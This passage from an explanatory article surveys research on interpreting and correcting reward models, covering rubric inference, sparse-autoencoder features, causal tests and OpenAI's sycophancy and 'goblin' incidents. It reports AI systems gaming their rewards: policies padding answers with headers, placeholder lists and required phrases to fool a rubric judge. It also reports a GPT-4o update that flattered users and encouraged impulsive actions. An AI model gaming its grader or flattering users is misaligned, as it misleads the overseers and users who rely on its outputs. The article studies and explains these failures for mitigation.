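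Guessing would give 50%, so 76% is only about halfway from chance to full agreement. On the other 24% of pairs, a developer relying on the rubric and judge would predict the wrong winner. Some of these pairs are probably near-ties, and in others the judge may have misapplied the rubric. ARGO also produces a single rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues say can be too coarse. The remaining disagreements may include preferences that no rubric has yet described, which an auditor would most want to find.

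The 76% may also overstate how much the rubric explains, because a capable judge already has some ability to recognise a good answer and would probably agree with the reward model fairly often under any sensible rubric.

The experts' rubrics became simpler as training improved them. Early versions capped the total score if an answer broke certain rules, for instance by inventing a citation. Later versions dropped most of the caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. A reader can see from the rubric what the judge is supposed to consider, but not how it trades the criteria off against each other. That part of the explanation is now inside the judge, which is itself a large neural network. The ARGO post doesn't test how faithfully judges follow the rubrics.

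### Splitting the score into features

ARGO needs only the reward model's outputs. Other methods use its activations, the numbers it computes internally, which are hard to interpret because a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts these activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text, and then approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. Researchers then examine the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

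In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a sparse autoencoder into a reward model called SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They used only the last token of each sentence, to capture the meaning of whole sentences rather than single words. They then discarded the model's upper layers, froze the autoencoder's encoder and trained the lower layers and a new output layer on about 80,000 preference pairs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the encoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

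The score is a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the end of the answer, and $w_i$ is the feature's learned weight. The example below uses three features with their actual weights and invented activations for two answers.

| Feature, as named by GPT-4o | Weight | Activation in A | Activation in B | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
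|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | 500 | 0 | +0.35 | 0 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | 0 | 500 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Total | | | | 1.15 | 0.36 |

The gap of 0.79 implies a 69% chance that a labeller prefers A. The harmful-advice feature accounts for a little over half of the gap and the ethics feature for the rest. The calculation feature adds the same amount to both scores, so it does not affect the preference.

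This arithmetic is exact, but the feature names are less reliable. GPT-4o named each feature from passages that activated it. The passages for "ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer further questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about tourists in a bar. Features that were rarely active in the test data have no useful name.

SARM's largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. In the comparison, the best scalar reward model with about 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features helped.

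They conclude that interpretability didn't reduce performance. This is plausible for the largest version, but the two smaller ones scored only 62.5 and 64.2, and the comparison includes no ordinary reward models of their size.

#### Finding features related to safety

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder to study reward models rather than to build one. They trained scalar reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward models' activations. To find the features most relevant to safety, they gave each one a contrast score:

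$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The terms $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are feature $i$'s total activations over the preferred and rejected answers. The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the safety relevance of the features with the strongest contrasts, and the researchers kept the 32 that received the top rating.

Shi and colleagues tested these features by using them to choose which training data to change. They scored each preference pair by how much more the preferred answer activated the safe features than the rejected answer did, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones. They then reversed the labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives the models' scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench with 5% of the labels reversed.

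| Method of choosing pairs | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Choosing which pairs' labels to reverse by their safety features did the most damage to safety scores and none to chat scores. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's safety score to 83.1. The features could also help clean the data. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one.

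These results show that researchers can use the features to find the pairs that teach a reward model about safety. The researchers changed the training data rather than the features, so the results don't show whether the reward model uses the features to compute its scores.

The highest-ranked feature also shows that a feature's name can be misleading. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its contrast score of +0.59 means it was more active in the preferred answers. The feature may respond to any discussion of discrimination, including criticism of it.

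### Learning from scores alone

A researcher without access to activations can still look for patterns in the scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with regression. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each answer in Anthropic's public preference dataset had each of 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then estimated how much each feature added to an answer's score:

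$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ allows for differences between prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score the regression doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ estimates the difference in score between texts with and without feature $\tau$ when the other features are the same.

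They compared a small open reward model before and after training on this dataset. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where the later model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the scores in the intended direction, although a well-written answer still received extra credit.

In 26% of pairs, the reward model still scored the answer people had rejected higher after training. Not all of these are clear mistakes. When both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% when both versions matched it. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other about as often as this reward model disagreed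 with its labels, so label noise could explain much of the 26%.

The regression can only detect features that the researchers thought to include. If the reward model favours something that isn't on the list but often appears in harmless answers, the coefficient for harmlessness will include that effect. The results also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and Revel and colleagues found that other labelling models sometimes gave different ones.

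#### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they did not have to choose features in advance. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens in models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those based on Google's Gemma 2.

The models scored answers very differently, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "love" and words such as "wonder" and "hope", while its Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments of code, but they also included "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups score badly because they often appear in the rejected answers of safety datasets.

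The human ranking used for comparison came from a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. "Black people" ranked around 200th of some 7,500 items among the visitors, but about 6,600th on average among the reward models. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for context, so the two rankings needn't match exactly, but a gap that large is a reason for caution about training a policy on these models' scores.

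The models also tended to give common words higher scores, partly because positive words are more common in English. With a correction for how positive each word is, the effect was clear in only two of the ten models for the question about the best thing ever, but in eight for the question about the worst.

A complete search is only practical for very short answers. For longer ones, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise or lower the score. Many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical strings that a policy would be unlikely to generate. The search therefore finds extremes in the scoring function, but further tests are needed to show which of them affect training.

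#### Biases from the base model

Both the "love" and "freedom" models were trained on the same preference data, which suggested that the difference came from the language models they were built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 versions of the question and two word lists compiled by psychologists. One list relates to agency, or pursuing individual goals, and the other to communion, or relationships with other people. In answers about the best thing ever, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed in answers about the worst thing ever.

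The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models gave to these words before any instruction tuning. The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families, using identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed until about a third of the way through.

Training on more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but in these experiments it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce it substantially. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The gap was also large between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

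A separate reward model can therefore have preferences that its annotations don't contain. Someone who read all the preference data behind the "love" and "freedom" models would not find out why they differ. A policy from the same model family may share its reward model's inherited preferences.

### Does the feature cause the score?

A named feature can correlate with high scores without causing them, because something else may produce both. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how easily this can mislead a researcher. They collected 2,000 answers to reasoning problems from GRPO training, half with high rewards and half with low ones. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed these answers, and looked for features that distinguished good reasoning from bad.

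Much of the method's apparent success came from picking features that separated the two sets of answers and then measuring the separation on those same features. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separate ones, the separation was 0.79 on the selected features but only 0.005 on all 16,384.

The researchers also checked whether something simpler than reasoning could tell the groups apart. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one. Guessing would give 0.50.

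| Information given to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the answer | 0.84 |
| Words and phrases, without digits or formatting cues | 0.83 |
| Length, whether the reasoning section ends properly, and whether there is a boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward answers were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete rather than how good the reasoning is.

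Completeness may well have caused some of the high rewards, since a program can't reward a missing answer. Calling the features "reasoning features" would be a mistake. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each experiment once, used an ordinary language model rather than a reward model, and did not intervene on any feature.

The same control would be useful for SAFER. Its 32 features come from contrasting preferred and rejected answers, which may also differ in length or in stock refusal phrases. Shi and colleagues compared their method with choosing pairs at random or by reward, but not with a simple text classifier. Searching for typical refusal phrases might find many of the same pairs.

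#### Testing by intervention

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that interpretability researchers often use "feature" for any meaningful information they can extract from activations, so calling something a feature doesn't imply that it corresponds to an underlying cause. A causal explanation has to predict how the output would have differed if someone had changed one factor and held everything else fixed.

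A researcher can use a scalar reward model's output weights to calculate how much each internal component appears to contribute to the score. Measuring a component's causal importance requires intervening on the model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two measures on two widely used open reward models, using about 695 preference pairs for each. If the calculated contributions were a good guide to causal importance, the two rankings of components would have a correlation close to 1. The average correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other.

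A component's direct contribution to the score can differ from its overall effect, partly because later layers process what earlier ones produce. A component may add a large amount directly that a later component cancels, or it may add nothing directly but change what later components do.

SARM largely avoids this problem in its last step. No layers come between the features and the score, so removing a feature's term changes the score by exactly the value of that term. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues' main causal test couldn't really fail. They multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature and found that safe answers scored higher, which has to happen if the feature is active in those answers and its contribution grows. The test doesn't show that safety is what activates the feature.

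*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which changes the answers instead of the model. It starts with a proposed explanation of why the reward model scored one answer above another, such as that the answer gives a concrete example. The test adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and has the same reward model score both again. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour should raise the score and removing it should lower the score.

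Even this can mislead, because adding an example also makes an answer longer. A careful version would include a second edit that adds the same amount of text without an example. Revel and colleagues ran a looser version of this test for SEAL, rewriting 1% of the dataset in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect.

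### Applying these methods to a policy that judges

Most of these methods don't depend on having a separate reward model.

| Method | What it needs | Use on a policy acting as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | Preferences between pairs of answers | Works in the same way |
| SEAL | Scores and a list of labelled features | Works, but needs many judgements |
| Single-token search | A score for every possible token | Expensive with written verdicts, cheap with the policy's own probabilities |
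| SAFER's feature search | Activations and preference pairs | Possible with access to the activations |
| SARM | A scalar output layer | Needs a different design |

ARGO could be especially informative for a judge that already has a rubric. A developer could use it to infer a rubric from the judge's verdicts and compare that with the one the judge was given. A large difference would suggest that the judge isn't following its instructions.

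Compute is a bigger obstacle for the other methods that use scores. SEAL's dataset has about 320,000 answers to score. A single-token search of a Llama 3 vocabulary requires 128,000 scores per question, so a judge that wrote 500 tokens per verdict would have to write 64 million tokens for each question.

The policy's own probabilities are much cheaper to search, because one pass through the model gives a probability for every possible next token. When Christian and colleagues first tried this on fine-tuned policies, they mostly got common words such as "The" and "A". In the 2026 work, they instead compared two policies using a weighted form of the implicit reward:

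$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two policies give to a token. If one policy gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the logarithms differ by 6.9. That difference would dominate an unweighted ranking, but the weighted score is only about 0.000003. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 scores about 0.48.

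With this formula, "freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 comparisons from a Gemma 2 model to a Llama 3 model, matching the pattern in the reward models. The method therefore works on policies, but it measures how they answer a question, and they might grade other answers by different standards.

Tools that use activations don't give separate reward models a clear advantage either. As Nadaf notes, researchers built almost all of them for language models that generate text, so they need adapting to a scalar output. For a judge that replies with one token, "Yes" or "No", the difference between the output weights for those two words is a close equivalent to a reward model's output layer. If the judge reasons in writing first, its verdict also depends on the text it happened to generate, and activations at the final token alone won't explain how it reached that verdict.

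A live policy is harder to study mainly because it keeps changing. The name a researcher gives a feature early in training may not fit it a thousand updates later, so the researcher has to repeat the analysis. A reward model that stays fixed during training needs inspecting only once, but the same is true of a frozen copy of the policy used as a judge.

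## Changing what a reward model rewards

A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a reward model can relabel the data and retrain, change the weights on separate scores, rewrite the scoring criteria, suppress some of the model's internal features, or drop the reward signal. Most experiments on these methods measure how the change affects the reward model's output, but few also train a policy on the new scores. Two incidents at OpenAI suggest that the policy can be harder to correct than the reward.

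### Relabelling and retraining

Relabelling changes a reward model only by changing its training examples. Suppose annotators comparing two answers that differ only in length pick the longer one 69% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels well scores the longer answer 0.8 higher, because $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69. To remove this bonus for length, the developer has to reverse the labels on 19 of every 100 such pairs, so that the longer answer wins half the time, and retrain the model.

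The SAFER experiments showed that a few well-chosen labels can have a large effect, but finding them took a search of the model's internal features. New labels are also slow to change preferences that a reward model inherits from its base model.

### Weighting separate scores

If a reward model has several outputs, the developer can adjust what it rewards without relabelling data. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which gives each answer 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, then combines them into one. ArmoRM learns these scores from ratings of individual answers, as the earlier HelpSteer project did. Ratings carry more information than preference pairs, since two answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same pair label as two rated 2 and 3.

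The example below uses invented scores for a long answer and a short one. Changing the weights reverses their order.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (long) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B (short) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Answer A scores higher whenever helpfulness has a weight above 0.625. The method's main advantage is that a developer can work this out before any training.

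ArmoRM itself has no fixed weights to adjust. Its total score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the score for quality $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its weight. A small network chooses the weights after reading the prompt, so safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem. Nadaf points out that any single set of weights would therefore misdescribe the model. To make brevity count for more everywhere, a developer would have to retrain this network or override its output.

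The second term corrects for length. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, so giving verbosity a weight of zero would still leave a length bonus in the helpfulness score. If helpfulness tends to rise by 0.4 for each extra point of verbosity, subtracting 0.4 times the verbosity score removes the trend. ArmoRM sets each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. This removes only the average trend, so a proof that needs every line receives the same penalty as a padded answer that is equally verbose.

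On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It scored 12 points higher on difficult chat pairs and 11 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on ordinary chat. ArmoRM also learned from additional data, so the weighting may not account for the whole improvement. These results don't show what happens when someone changes a weight by hand. Zhang and colleagues, who built SARM, write that the individual scores are still opaque and that rating many qualities raises annotation costs. A score labelled "helpfulness" is a prediction from the model's hidden representation and can contain its own biases.

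Earlier in 2024, *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* replaced learned preference scores with a hand-built "white-box" formula. The formula multiplies an incentive for length, a penalty for repetition and a measure of relevance to the question, which is calculated differently for different types of question. The researchers used this formula as the reward for PPO. In a preliminary run that rewarded length alone, the policy exploited the reward by producing repetitive text, even though the researchers knew exactly what the reward measured. They added the repetition penalty in response.

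### Rewriting the criteria

A developer can change what a rubric-reading judge rewards by editing a sentence of the rubric. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) measures the effect on 398 pairs of answers. When the researchers changed a criterion to favour one answer in each pair, the log-odds of the judge choosing that answer rose by 4.58 on average. A shift of that size multiplies the odds by nearly 100, which would raise a 10% chance of choosing the answer to about 92%. The judge in this study reasons in compressed internal vectors instead of words, so its criteria are easy to edit even though nobody can read its reasoning.

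A change that strongly affects a reward model's verdicts may not have the intended effect on a policy trained against it. Sodhi and colleagues didn't test how editing ARGO's rubrics affects a policy. They call for experiments in which researchers edit a rubric, train a policy against a judge that uses the edited version, and check whether the targeted behaviour changes without new problems appearing.

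In a related test in *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the rubric to the policy as extra text, rather than to a judge as instructions. The policy saw it alongside preference pairs during DPO, less and less often as training continued, and never during evaluation. The rubric had a considerable effect on learning. The training gradients with and without it had a cosine similarity between 0.74 and 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction.

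After a round of training, the policy reviews its own failures and proposes changes to the rubric. To separate the effect of the edit from that of extra training, Chen and colleagues continued one run with the edited rubric and a matching run with the old one. The edit had mixed effects, even though the feedback behind it came partly from evaluation questions, which should have made it look better than it would on new questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that editing a rubric reliably improves a policy. It also doesn't settle the question Sodhi and colleagues raised, because no judge used the rubric to compute rewards.

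### When a policy learns how the judge reads

A developer controls a rubric's wording, but the policy's reward depends on how the judge interprets it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured how far that interpretation can drift from the intended meaning. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics averaging nearly 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks.

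After 600 steps on the medical data, the training judge judged that the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers met 88% of the criteria, while the stronger judge put the figure at 49%. On the scientific data, the figures were 90% and 46%. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Some criteria make such shortcuts easy. For example, a rubric for a question about a children's elbow injury requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", which a policy can include without explaining anything.

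To discourage shortcuts, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion is rewarded only some of the time. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

Suppose one answer beats the average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. The standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second, so the first answer's reward is noisier. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

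The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Criteria ignored | Medical, 8B | Science, 8B | Medical, 4B | Science, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 41.6 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 | 23.9 | 47.0 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 | 26.2 | 43.7 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The 8-billion-parameter science policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped during training. The peaks were similar, so dropout would help much less if a developer could tell when to stop training. On the training rubrics, the full-rubric reward with dropout stayed within about 2 points of the ordinary run's.

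The medical gains may be noise. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. When they repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, the score fell from 26.2 to 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. The 6- and 7-point gains on science with the larger policy are more convincing.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when several of them ask for the same thing. If three criteria share a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time. Using blocks raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two medical runs.

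Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most. This lowered the medical score from 28.2 to 27.0. They suggest this weighting may concentrate training on the criteria the policy is already learning to exploit.

### Suppressing features inside the scorer

A scalar reward model has no rubric to edit, but a developer with access to its activations can change them instead. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach against format bias, a reward model's tendency to give higher scores to answers with headings, lists and bold text.

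To build SteerRM, researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 formatted answers and copies of them with only the formatting removed. Using existing sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, they chose ten features that responded strongly and consistently to formatting. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero, reconstructs the activations and passes them through the remaining layers. The model's weights don't change.

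Researchers can choose features by comparing matched answers, without trusting the features' names, which can be misleading. For example, GPT-4o-mini described one formatting feature as being about "key features or attributes of items or concepts", but the passages that activate it show that it responds to the double asterisks used for bold text.

The researchers tested six reward models on RM-Bench, where the correct answer may have better, equal or worse formatting than the wrong one. They also tried a simpler method that subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's activations. The figures are average accuracies over the six models.

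| Method | Correct answer better formatted | Same formatting | Wrong answer better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

SteerRM gained 7.3 points where formatting favoured the wrong answer. It lost 5.1 points where formatting favoured the correct one, as expected when a model loses a shortcut that had been helping. The loss of about 1 point on equally formatted answers is the better measure of damage. Subtracting the average difference damaged the models far more, probably because that difference also contains information about quality.

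Sun and colleagues' results suggest that suppression only partly corrects for format, although they conclude that it eliminates differences based on format. If style had no effect, accuracy would be about the same in all three columns, but the gap between the outer columns only shrank from 42 points to 30. Other differences in style, such as length, may account for some of the remaining gap.

Features found in one reward model don't transfer safely to another. When the researchers applied one model's formatting features to the Tulu 3 reward model, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% where the wrong answer was better formatted. But accuracy fell by 10 points where the answers were equally formatted, and overall accuracy dropped from 66.5% to 60.0%. Someone using this method would need to repeat the search for features in each reward model and check for losses in accuracy.

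The method may also work for other biases. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0% on 200 maths and coding problems, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy on any of the corrected scores.

SARM can be adjusted more directly because it computes its reward as a weighted sum of sparse features. Zhang and colleagues selected the feature most strongly associated with preferred answers to safety prompts and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the score distribution for preferred answers to safety prompts shifted clearly upward, while the distribution for all other answers, including rejected answers to the same prompts, stayed largely unchanged.

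The rise follows from the arithmetic, so the stability of the other scores is more informative. However, Zhang and colleagues show both effects only in graphs, with no effect size, and don't report accuracy after the change. A poorly named feature could also cause side effects. For example, doubling the weight of "ethical considerations" would increase the reward for routine offers to answer more questions as well.

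### Adding and removing reward signals

Companies often train on several reward signals at once, and adding one can weaken the others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

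According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes in the update together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the primary signal's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 0.6 higher. Adding the ratings with a weight of 0.5 cuts the candid answer's lead to 0.1. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher overall.

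Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's automated tests and a small trial with users also gave good results, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt as a stopgap, then began restoring the previous version of the model three days after the release. It's unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because the update also included changes involving memory and newer data, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the ratings' effect.

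#### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a verbal habit to one reward signal. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

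The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality with a system prompt that called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

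This investigation needed outputs and separately recorded scores, not access to activations. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a trained reward model or a prompted judge computed the Nerdy reward. In either case, keeping this reward separate let the company compare it with the others and find which one favoured goblins.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt as in answers with it. The same policy weights produce both kinds of answer, so training on one can change the other.

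Reusing the policy's answers as training data could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It also found unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet goblins and gremlins appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

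The case supports one of the main arguments for separate reward signals, because OpenAI could identify the faulty one and remove it. But removing it affects only future training. The habit was already in the policy's weights and in saved training data, which the company had to clean separately. The fall in GPT-5.4 came from withdrawing a prompt, which did not change the policy.

GPT-5.5 is not a clean test of how long such a habit lasts, because part of its training came before the fixes. A better test would be to remove the signal, continue training the same policy on filtered data and measure how quickly goblins disappear from its outputs.

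### Changing the criteria of a policy that judges itself

If the policy grades its own answers, a developer can change the criteria by editing the grading prompt. The new wording applies to the next batch, without retraining a second model. A separate prompted judge can be changed the same way, but its weights stay fixed unless the developer trains it. A live policy's judgement can change with every update, even if the prompt stays the same, in arrangements like DeepSeek-V4's, where training updates the policy's writing and judging together.

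A policy trained to write playful answers might gradually grade playfulness more generously. If it had picked up the goblin habit, it might also have given goblins higher scores, and the developer would have had no separate signal to remove. A developer can check whether the policy's grading has changed by having each new version regrade a fixed set of answers with the same prompt and comparing the scores.

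Using a frozen copy of the policy as the judge prevents this drift but not exploitation, as Zhou's arithmetic experiments showed.

RubricOpt gives the policy even more control by letting it rewrite the criteria that guide its own training. To limit the changes, a program rejects edits that lack proper references to evidence, stray from a fixed set of eight qualities or alter too much text at once. This leaves a readable record of every change to the wording, but the record doesn't show whether the updated policy still interprets the unchanged clauses as it did before.

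## How a trained scorer does on examples unlike its annotations

A reward model learns from a fixed set of annotations, but it has to score whatever the policy writes. The new examples can differ from the annotated ones in several ways. The table uses the example of a scorer trained on people's choices between chat answers.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompt, but not the kind of prompt | Another request for a dinner recipe |
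| The wording or layout of the answer | The same recipe as a paragraph instead of a numbered list |
| The subject or language | A Python function, or a recipe in Spanish |
| The model that wrote the answer | A recipe from a model released a year later |
| The people whose preferences count | Professional cooks instead of casual users |

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs, which they set aside at random from the annotated data before training. These pairs have new prompts, but the subjects, the models that wrote the answers and the people who labelled them are the same as in training. Held-out accuracy therefore covers only the first row and ordinary variation in wording.

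### How a biased scorer passes the held-out test

Suppose that the better answer is the longer one in 80% of the annotated pairs, because longer answers are often more complete. One scorer has learned to favour length. It is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer, but only 30% of the time when it is shorter. Another scorer scores answers on their content and is right 78% of the time in both cases.

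| Test pairs | Better answer is longer in | Scorer that favours length | Scorer that judges content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 80% of pairs | 78% | 78% |
| Balanced for length | 50% of pairs | 60% | 78% |
| Mostly padded wrong answers | 20% of pairs | 42% | 78% |

The two scorers do equally well on the held-out pairs and differ only on the balanced test. A developer could run that test on the existing labels by splitting the held-out pairs according to which answer is longer, but this only works for biases the developer already suspects.

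### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model detects an error when the wrong answer looks better. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers, both right and wrong, so a scorer can't succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. In the chat questions, correct answers average 40 tokens in the short style and 423 in the formatted one.

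Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them, the right answer has the richer style in another three, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the three hard ones.

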